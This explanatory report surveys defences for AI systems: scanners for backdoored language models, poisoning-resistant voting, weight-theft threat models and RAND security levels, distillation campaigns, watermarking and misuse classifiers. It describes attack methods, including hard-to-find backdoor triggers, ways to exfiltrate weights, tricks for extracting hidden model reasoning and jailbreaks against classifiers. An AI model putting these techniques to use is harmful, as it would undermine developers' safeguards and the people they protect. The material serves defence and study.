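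The tests covered a narrow set of attacks. The group planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the scanner would find one planted in the much larger body of pretraining data. The group also used a different final test for each behaviour, comparing text to detect the fixed sentence and checking code for security flaws, so a company looking for some other behaviour might need to write a new test. Microsoft reports in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an interface.

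Attackers can choose triggers that are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors that need two phrases, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. A scanner that tries one string at a time could miss them.

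*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because models contain countless harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's results are evidence against this, since many of its test models revealed memorised poison without being given the trigger. The problem of harmless rules is harder to answer, because a scanner can find a string that changes a model's behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the change is malicious.

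Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. In prompt injection the order is reversed, and the attacker can study a filter and then adapt to it. A developer can also rescan old data with a new tool, even years later, but attackers can practise against filters that developers have published.

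Hu's group consider it more practical to check what a deployed agent does than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run the attacker's command to do any damage, so limiting its permissions can help here, as it does against prompt injection. Running the agent in an isolated environment can also help. These controls suit agents better than chatbots, since a chatbot doesn't need any special permission to mislead a reader with a false claim.

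### Voting among separately trained models

One defence provably limits the effect of poisoned examples. As in the unlearning method that splits up the data, the developer trains a separate model on each of, say, 1,000 parts that don't overlap. The models then vote on, for example, whether an email is spam, and the majority wins. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one poisoned example affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

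Suppose the vote is 620 to 380. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so the result is certain to survive k poisoned examples if

620 − k > 380 + k,

which means that k must be less than 120. With 119 poisoned examples, the worst case is a vote of 501 to 499. With 120, it could be a tie. The guarantee covers any poison, including examples that no filter would catch. It doesn't require anyone to find the poison either.

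The guarantee applies to one decision at a time and means only that the poison hasn't changed the result. If the models would have been wrong without the poison, the vote will still be wrong. To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the winning side would need at least 751 of the 1,000 votes. The method is also cautious, because it assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control the model trained on it, when in practice one example will often have no effect.

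Training 1,000 models may be affordable for a small classifier, but the loss of quality would be severe for a large language model. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens among 1,000 models would leave 13 billion for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 650 million parameters, far smaller than the models people use for difficult work. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to produce each answer.

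Voting on text is also difficult. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so counting identical answers would rarely produce a majority. The models could vote on each token instead, but a 200-token answer would need 200 votes, and one close vote would weaken the guarantee for the whole answer.

### Artists who alter their own images

Data owners sometimes alter their own data. Many artists object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed two free tools for them, Glaze and Nightshade, which change a picture in ways that people barely notice but that distort what a model learns from it.

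Glaze protects an artist's style. It might alter a realistic portrait so that a model detects features of abstract painting, and a generator trained on many such portraits then imitates the artist poorly. Nightshade poisons training data to make unauthorised training costly. It can alter pictures of dogs so that a model learns to associate the word "dog" with features of cats. If a company trains on enough of these pictures, its generator may draw cats when users ask for dogs.

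In 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, a method that detects and removes such protection. They trained it on pictures with and without the alterations, so that it learned to recognise the added pattern and could subtract it. It was highly accurate at detecting Nightshade, and its training also helped against other tools, including Glaze. A company could use a similar method to remove the protection from pictures before training on them.

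Nightshade's developers had already warned that it might not work against future methods. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, responded to LightShed by describing them as a deterrent. He argued that obstacles are still useful if they make it easier for companies to work with artists than to take their pictures without asking. That is a reasonable case for using the tools against companies that collect images in bulk without cleaning them. The tools offer less protection against a determined company, because an artist has to choose the alteration before publishing a picture, and the company can keep its copy until someone finds a way to remove the alteration.

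## Preventing the theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can keep the copy indefinitely. The developer can ban a customer, change a filter or withdraw the model from sale, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

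A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers are separate programs, which the thief doesn't have to run. Retraining the model to drop its refusals costs only a tiny fraction of the original training. According to RAND, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

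Model weights are easier to guard than many of a developer's other assets because they fill a very large file that most people who use the model never need to read directly. By contrast, an engineer can memorise the architecture, and much of the training data was already public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, breaking the login system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a poorly protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or blackmailing staff.

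Researchers have found real examples of most of these attacks, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also bribe employees, even at a company with excellent software security.

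RAND ranks attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
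| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

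The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by attacking systems built to each one. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company. They rated eight of the 38 attacks as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

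The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about state attackers. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND warns that its estimates may understate the threat, because most advanced state operations never become public. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

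### Fewer copies, fewer people, fewer ways in

Every extra copy of a model's weights is another target. If a researcher leaves one on a poorly guarded test server, a thief can steal it without getting past the defences around the original. A developer therefore has to know where all the copies are before most other measures can work. Under RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), developers keep all copies in a central store on dedicated machines.

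RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, and others said that such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing this conflict by restricting what people can do with their access. A researcher who wants to test a model or train it further can use a program that starts the job and returns the results, but has no command for copying the weights. Someone who steals the researcher's login can then use only the same program.

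A few jobs, such as moving the weights to a new data centre, require direct access to them. For these, the developer can separate duties by dividing the decryption key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

Inference machines, which run the finished model, are hard to protect because they have to hold the weights in usable form while accepting requests from outside. Developers harden them by allowing only approved code to run and by removing every program the model doesn't need, which leaves attackers fewer places to find a flaw. These restrictions also slow down engineers, who can no longer log in and try out a quick fix.

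### Limits on outgoing data

Because the weights are so large, a developer can also make them slow to steal by capping how much data leaves the machines that hold them. If a model has N parameters, each stored in b bits, and the connection carries r bits a second, copying the model takes at least

t = N × b / r.

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes (16 bits) each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief can compress it before sending it, for example to four bits per parameter. The compressed model is somewhat less accurate but usually still useful.

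| Size of the stolen copy | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter (2 terabytes) | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) | 7 minutes | 46 days |

The effect on legitimate users depends on what the machines are for. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 30,000 tokens a second, which is enough for 300 researchers to each receive 100 tokens a second but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. This may be one reason why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea. Some called it extremely useful and said it need not hamper legitimate use, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm such use.

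A limit that allows theft in 46 days protects the weights only if someone notices and stops the theft within that time. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer who doesn't want to rely on detection has to set the limit much lower. For the four-bit copy to take three years to steal, the limit would have to be about 42 kilobits a second, or roughly 1,300 tokens a second for all users combined.

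The method also works badly for small models. At the limit of 1 megabit per second, an attacker would need only about nine hours to copy a model with 8 billion parameters compressed to four bits each.

A limit on the rate of outgoing data must cover every route by which the weights could leave. It doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or slow a backup that travels over a separate, faster connection. If two sites hold the same model and each has its own limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls both can send half from each and finish in half the time. The limit should also be in hardware, since an intruder who has taken over the software could raise a software limit. Even a limit that completely prevented theft of the weights wouldn't stop someone from training a copy on the model's answers.

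### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

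The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable models would work inside the company. It puts them on a network with no connection to the outside world, so they could not serve the public. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with these controls:

- Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run in an enclave. Staff cannot write and run code there interactively. When a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs elsewhere on the isolated network.
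- Hardware caps the data leaving the enclave. The cap is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, though the draft leaves the actual figure to each developer. To save capacity, the enclave can discard a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its final answer.
- Larger transfers, such as moving a model to another enclave, travel on encrypted disks.
- Operations on the weights need approval from two people. Two must also be present in the secure area at all times, and anyone without the highest of five levels of staff clearance needs an escort.
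- Metal shielding around the equipment blocks radio signals that could reveal what it is processing. The racks that hold the weights must weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

A developer can't add most of these measures in an emergency. Shielding has to go into the walls during construction, and chip makers need to know which security features a customer wants before they finish the design. Vetting staff and checking suppliers also take time. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore covers only the measures that require years of preparation.

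Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. Such training may be impractical if the data has to travel on disks, but the group isn't sure that any long-distance connection can withstand a determined state. Private companies also lack a government's powers to investigate staff, and privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely companies can monitor their staff. The draft reports no test of a complete system, so the design's effect on security and on the pace of research is still unknown.

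### Hardware that keeps custody of the weights

Banks and other companies often keep cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs or decrypts messages without releasing the keys. RAND recommends developing a similar device for model weights. It would take in a question and return an answer, but would have no command for exporting the weights. An intruder who took over the surrounding server could misuse the model during the intrusion but could not steal the weights.

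This device is still a proposal. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked building a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. They ranked confidential computing fourth, and it is the closest option developers can already buy. But Thiergart's group finds that current chips fall short of SL5. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor to isolate their memory. The group wants the GPU to be able to refuse access by itself, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

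An attacker may also be able to combine harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, a chip might approve each of a hundred small calculations even though their combined output contains the weights. To prevent this, the chip could check the order of operations as well as each operation, or accept only larger blocks of preverified code. Both approaches are still at an early stage.

### Scattering weights in GPU memory

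Many developers run their models on rented GPUs in data centres that they don't control. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that even NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The mode restricts who can read that memory, but anyone who bypasses the restriction gets usable weights.

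These weights are also easy to interpret. The software that runs a model usually stores each layer in one long stretch of memory, so an attacker who copies the raw memory can work out which bytes belong together. CloakLM is a software system that removes this order in three ways:

1. It loads the model's layers in random order.
2. It scatters each layer over 2-megabyte pages in random places in the GPU's memory, and can reshuffle them while the model is running.
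3. It fills spare capacity on the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

The system keeps a map of where everything is, so the model itself works as usual.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks. In the first, they tried to rebuild a model from a copy of the GPU's memory. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. In the second, they stole a small binary classifier by intercepting data on the connection to the GPU. They simulated this attack in software because they didn't have the special hardware. The stolen copy matched the original's accuracy of about 90% without CloakLM, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with it, the same as guessing.

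In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, CloakLM didn't measurably slow the model's answers once it was running. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds longer for the largest. The paper gives this as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which fits only if each parameter takes up one byte. Shuffling the memory added about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Repeating the shuffle during use had little effect at up to about once every thousand steps, but more frequent shuffling slowed the model down.

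The evidence for CloakLM's security is weaker. It is meant to make rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training a new one, but an eight-hour attempt provides little evidence of whether it does. Both attacks followed earlier methods, and an attacker who knows about the shuffling might find a better way to match the scattered pages. CloakLM also works only if nobody has taken over the computer that runs the model, because such an intruder could read the map. It is therefore a low-overhead extra obstacle for thieves who can reach the hardware or the network around it, but it does not protect against one who logs in with an administrator's password.

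### Which level developers have reached

There is little public evidence of how many of these measures AI developers have adopted, and most of it is informed guesswork. RAND reported in 2024 that many of its experts believed organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures in a related framework for research secrets. This is their impression, and they did not audit any company.

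A task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so it evidently doesn't think any developer had reached that level by March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's draft. Their involvement shows interest at those companies but doesn't commit them to anything.

Outsiders would struggle to check a developer's claim to have reached SL3 or SL4. RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a certification scheme, and says that companies can reach the same degree of security by somewhat different means. Gekker's experts ranked developing audits for AI companies seventh in importance, so this gap is well known.

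### Research insights

A thief who learns how the developer made the weights may not need to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

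Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are small and exist in many places. A developer can confine the weights to a few servers, but an insight may be in code, meeting notes, chat messages and the memories of dozens of people. A limit on outgoing data is useless for protecting insights, because a ten-page memo takes about a quarter of a second to send at 1 megabit a second, and an employee can accidentally reveal the main idea over dinner. Brass-Gershovich's group lists 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts they consulted considered the human ones, such as careless conversation, highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

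The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team might know how the developer selects its training data and another how it adjusts the training process, with neither able to read the other's files. This limits what a single spy or careless employee can reveal. It also makes research harder, since people often get ideas from colleagues on other projects. The measures at the two lowest levels for insights are ordinary good practice and cause little disruption. The two highest may involve isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to disrupt work more than the corresponding levels for weights.

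A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. For example, it might protect the weights at level 4 and the insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting only the insights would make little sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

### Openly released weights

These measures cannot keep weights secret once a developer has published them for anyone to download. RAND therefore argues that developers should consider, before releasing a model, whether its risks justify controlling access to it.

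A company that trains an open model further on its own confidential data has good reason to protect the new weights, even though anyone can download the original model. The new weights are not public and may contain some of that data.

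## Protecting a model from copying and misuse through its interface

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the answers it gets as a customer. The developer can't simply withhold the answers that make good training examples, because they are also the useful answers customers pay for. Misuse raises a similar problem, since a criminal's question may look just like a student's.

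### From algebra to distillation

Early attacks targeted much simpler models. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that attackers could copy models that companies offered through online prediction services. One common type, logistic regression, might take two numbers about a loan applicant, x₁ and x₂, and return the probability p that the applicant will repay. It follows the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

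where w₁, w₂ and b are the numbers the model learned in training. An attacker can work them out from three queries (values rounded):

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

If a service returns probabilities, an attacker can copy a model with n inputs using only n + 1 well-chosen queries. Returning only "yes" or "no" means the attacker needs more queries, but it doesn't prevent copying.

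Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. Someone copying such a model instead uses distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student has different weights but can acquire many of the teacher's abilities. It may not learn to refuse the same requests and, like a stolen model, it comes without the teacher's filters.

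### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access. They mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks.

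In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, which cover different lengths of time.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
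| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Anthropic had already written to two US senators about Alibaba on 10 June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic's count in the letter was 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Most of the 151 million must therefore have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found older traffic it had missed.

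Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February report using network addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its public product plans.

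Anthropic is making these claims against its competitors, and neither report includes the account records that outsiders would need to check them. Anthropic also used the February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Its logs are better evidence of who sent the requests than of how the senders used the answers. In some cases, though, the requests themselves suggest that the purpose was training. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude clean up captured reasoning for use as training data, and that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software.

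The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who argues that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. The Chinese government has also rejected the allegations.

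Other American developers report similar activity. In February, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same article notes that these developers also face accusations of training on others' work without permission. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

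*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the accusations. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but some details are hard to reconcile with the public record. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek first released both before GPT-5 came out. The claim could be true only of later versions, which the advisory doesn't specify. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use.

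The most disputed accusation is that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5. A White House official made this claim in July, and Shen (2026) then reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for it. The agencies' advisory repeats the claim, while Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mostly concerns a different line of models, Opus. Large-scale querying by Chinese companies seems well supported, since several developers describe it independently. It is much less certain how much of any particular model's ability came from distillation.

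### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It works against someone with a single account, but a company with thousands can stay below any reasonable cap. The 16 million exchanges in the February report come to about 670 per account in total. In September, Anthropic described a ten-day period in which Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about

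300,000 / (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6

requests per account per day. Many office workers send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop Moonshot would make the service useless to them.

Identity checks make accounts harder to create. Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. The checks also burden honest users, who have to hand over personal documents and may lose access if they lack the right ones.

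Well-funded copiers can pay to get around these checks. If a convincing false identity cost $20, 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Attackers also use access keys stolen from real companies, so the account may already belong to a verified customer.

### Finding accounts that work together

Developers can learn more by looking at accounts as a group. One account that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is unremarkable. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

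Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the government advisory, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately. An honest company that runs automated jobs overnight may show some of these signs too, so a developer that bans accounts on such evidence alone will cut off some honest customers.

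Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all of its accounts together. Even that may only delay the distillation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

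A campaign can also spread its requests across several developers and cloud platforms, so each sees only a small part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic believes US competition law makes such sharing harder than it should be, and has asked Congress to help.

Some ways of copying a model leave no unusual pattern in the questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Real people wrote these questions for real purposes, so a filter that looks for repetitive prompts would catch few of them. The practice also exposed private information to Anthropic, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

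A company can avoid querying a model itself by buying records of other people's conversations with it. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, and that MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is hard to prevent because the conversations can come from legitimate accounts. A developer can forbid resale in its terms, but it can't see what customers do with the answers they receive.

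### Hiding the reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can be more useful than the answer to someone training a copy of the model, because it shows how to reach the answer. If the response to a maths problem includes the working as well as the answer "17", the copy can learn a method that it can use on other problems, rather than just one correct result.

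Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Claude's interface returns a coded reference to the reasoning. The customer's software sends this reference back when the conversation continues, so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in a new conversation. Another company tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to see which would reveal the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

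With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation that the model's reasoning depends on, because attackers often made such edits to expose the reasoning. The restriction may inconvenience programmers who shorten or correct conversations for legitimate reasons. Hiding the reasoning also means that a customer who gets a wrong answer can't see where the model went wrong, and an auditor has less to examine.

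Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't protect its answers, which still contain working code and finished analyses. A copier can also ask the model to explain a completed answer step by step, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. The explanation may differ from the original reasoning but still be good training material. A developer couldn't refuse such requests without also refusing students who want to understand a solution.

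### Altering the answers

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful as training data. The government advisory recommends subtle changes for suspected copiers. Help Net Security reports that these include shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style, and different routes to the same correct result. The developer can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. For confirmed copiers, the agencies would let the developer alter answers more freely.

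Secrecy is useful because a copier who receives an error message will switch accounts, while one who receives slightly poor answers may keep collecting them. But secrecy also makes mistakes more harmful. A wrongly flagged hospital might base decisions on a weaker model while paying for a stronger one, and wouldn't know to complain. Few customers are attempting distillation, so even a fairly accurate detector could flag many innocent ones. Changing only the style of answers would reduce the harm, but probably also the protection.

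Copiers can test for altered answers too. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, and automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. A copier could send the same question through two unrelated accounts and compare the replies, or ask questions it already knows the answers to.

### Proving that someone made a copy

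The defences described so far are meant to prevent copying or make it less worthwhile. Watermarks and fingerprints instead help a developer show afterwards that a rival's model learned from the developer's model.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half at every step, and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test computes

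z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2),

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 140 has z ≈ 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts if the choices were independent.

A student model that trains on watermarked answers may pick up a weak preference for green tokens, which takes more text to detect than the original watermark. If the student chose green tokens 51% of the time, the developer would need about 62,500 tokens of its output to reach z = 5, an amount that is easy to collect from a public model.

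The copier can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them. Wang and Luan list paraphrasing, word substitution and translation into another language and back among the ways to remove text watermarks, and cite a proof that one type of watermark becomes less robust as the number of edits grows. Watermarking also limits the model's choice of words, which can lower quality if it strongly favours certain words. It works poorly for short answers and for code, where there may be only one right way to write a line.

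A fingerprint is a rare behaviour that identifies a particular model. For example, a developer can train its model to answer a few meaningless secret questions with specific nonsense words, then ask a suspect model the same questions. Fingerprints are well suited to detecting stolen weights, because anyone who copies the weights also copies the behaviour. A model trained only on the original's answers is less likely to inherit the fingerprint, because the copier would have to ask a question that triggers it.

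Convincing evidence of copying would require several things:

- The developer must fix the test before looking at the suspect model, for instance by publishing a hash of its secret questions. Otherwise it could try thousands of questions and report only those that matched.
- It must run the same test on unrelated models to find out how often they match by accident.
- It must rule out innocent explanations. Customers post chatbot answers online, so a model trained on ordinary web pages may absorb some of them. A rival's chatbot that calls itself Claude is weak evidence for this reason.
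- It must connect the result to unauthorised access, for example through account records that show who collected the answers.

An independent expert may also need the watermark key or the suspect's training data, which neither company will want to hand over. A conclusive result could support a lawsuit or sanctions, but it won't remove the copy.

### Screening for misuse

Developers also screen traffic for dangerous requests using misuse classifiers, which are separate models that estimate whether a text breaks a rule. One classifier can check the request before the main model replies, and another can check the reply as it appears and cut it off partway. Checking the reply is useful because an attacker can disguise a question, but the answer has to contain the dangerous information in some usable form.

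Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. Its developers write a plain-language list, called a constitution, of what the model may and may not discuss. The list might permit questions about how household chemicals react and prohibit instructions for making nerve gas. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, some disguised or in other languages, and the classifiers train on these. The developers can cover a new danger by extending the list and generating more examples.

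To test the system, Anthropic offered outside testers money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. It also ran a large collection of computer-generated jailbreaks against the model with and without the classifiers. An early version of the system refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported that an improved version blocked the great majority of the generated attacks and added few wrongful refusals, but made the model considerably more expensive to run.

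The successor, which Anthropic presented in January 2026, reduces that expense by screening in two stages. A cheap check that uses signals from inside the main model examines every exchange. It forwards suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Suppose the cheap check adds 0.2% to the cost of an exchange, the stronger one adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges go to the second stage. The average extra cost is then

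0.2% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.7%.

The initial, low-compute check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic reported that this system used much less computing power and wrongly refused fewer requests than the first system. Testers still occasionally found ways past both systems. All of these results come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers.

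Safeguards against misuse can also hinder copying. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because it judged them less well protected. A strong filter on one model may therefore mostly redirect an attacker to a comparable model if that model has a weaker filter.

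Classifiers are less reliable when the same information can help or harm. Anthropic describes two researchers with links to state programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins. The researchers described their aims as largely medical, and Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let them proceed. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to assess new research with possible medical uses. A stricter classifier would have blocked many scientists working on painkillers.

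In other cases, the harm isn't visible in any single exchange. One Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. Only information from outside the conversations showed that the apps presented the personas as real people and charged users to talk to them.

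### A patient attacker with many accounts

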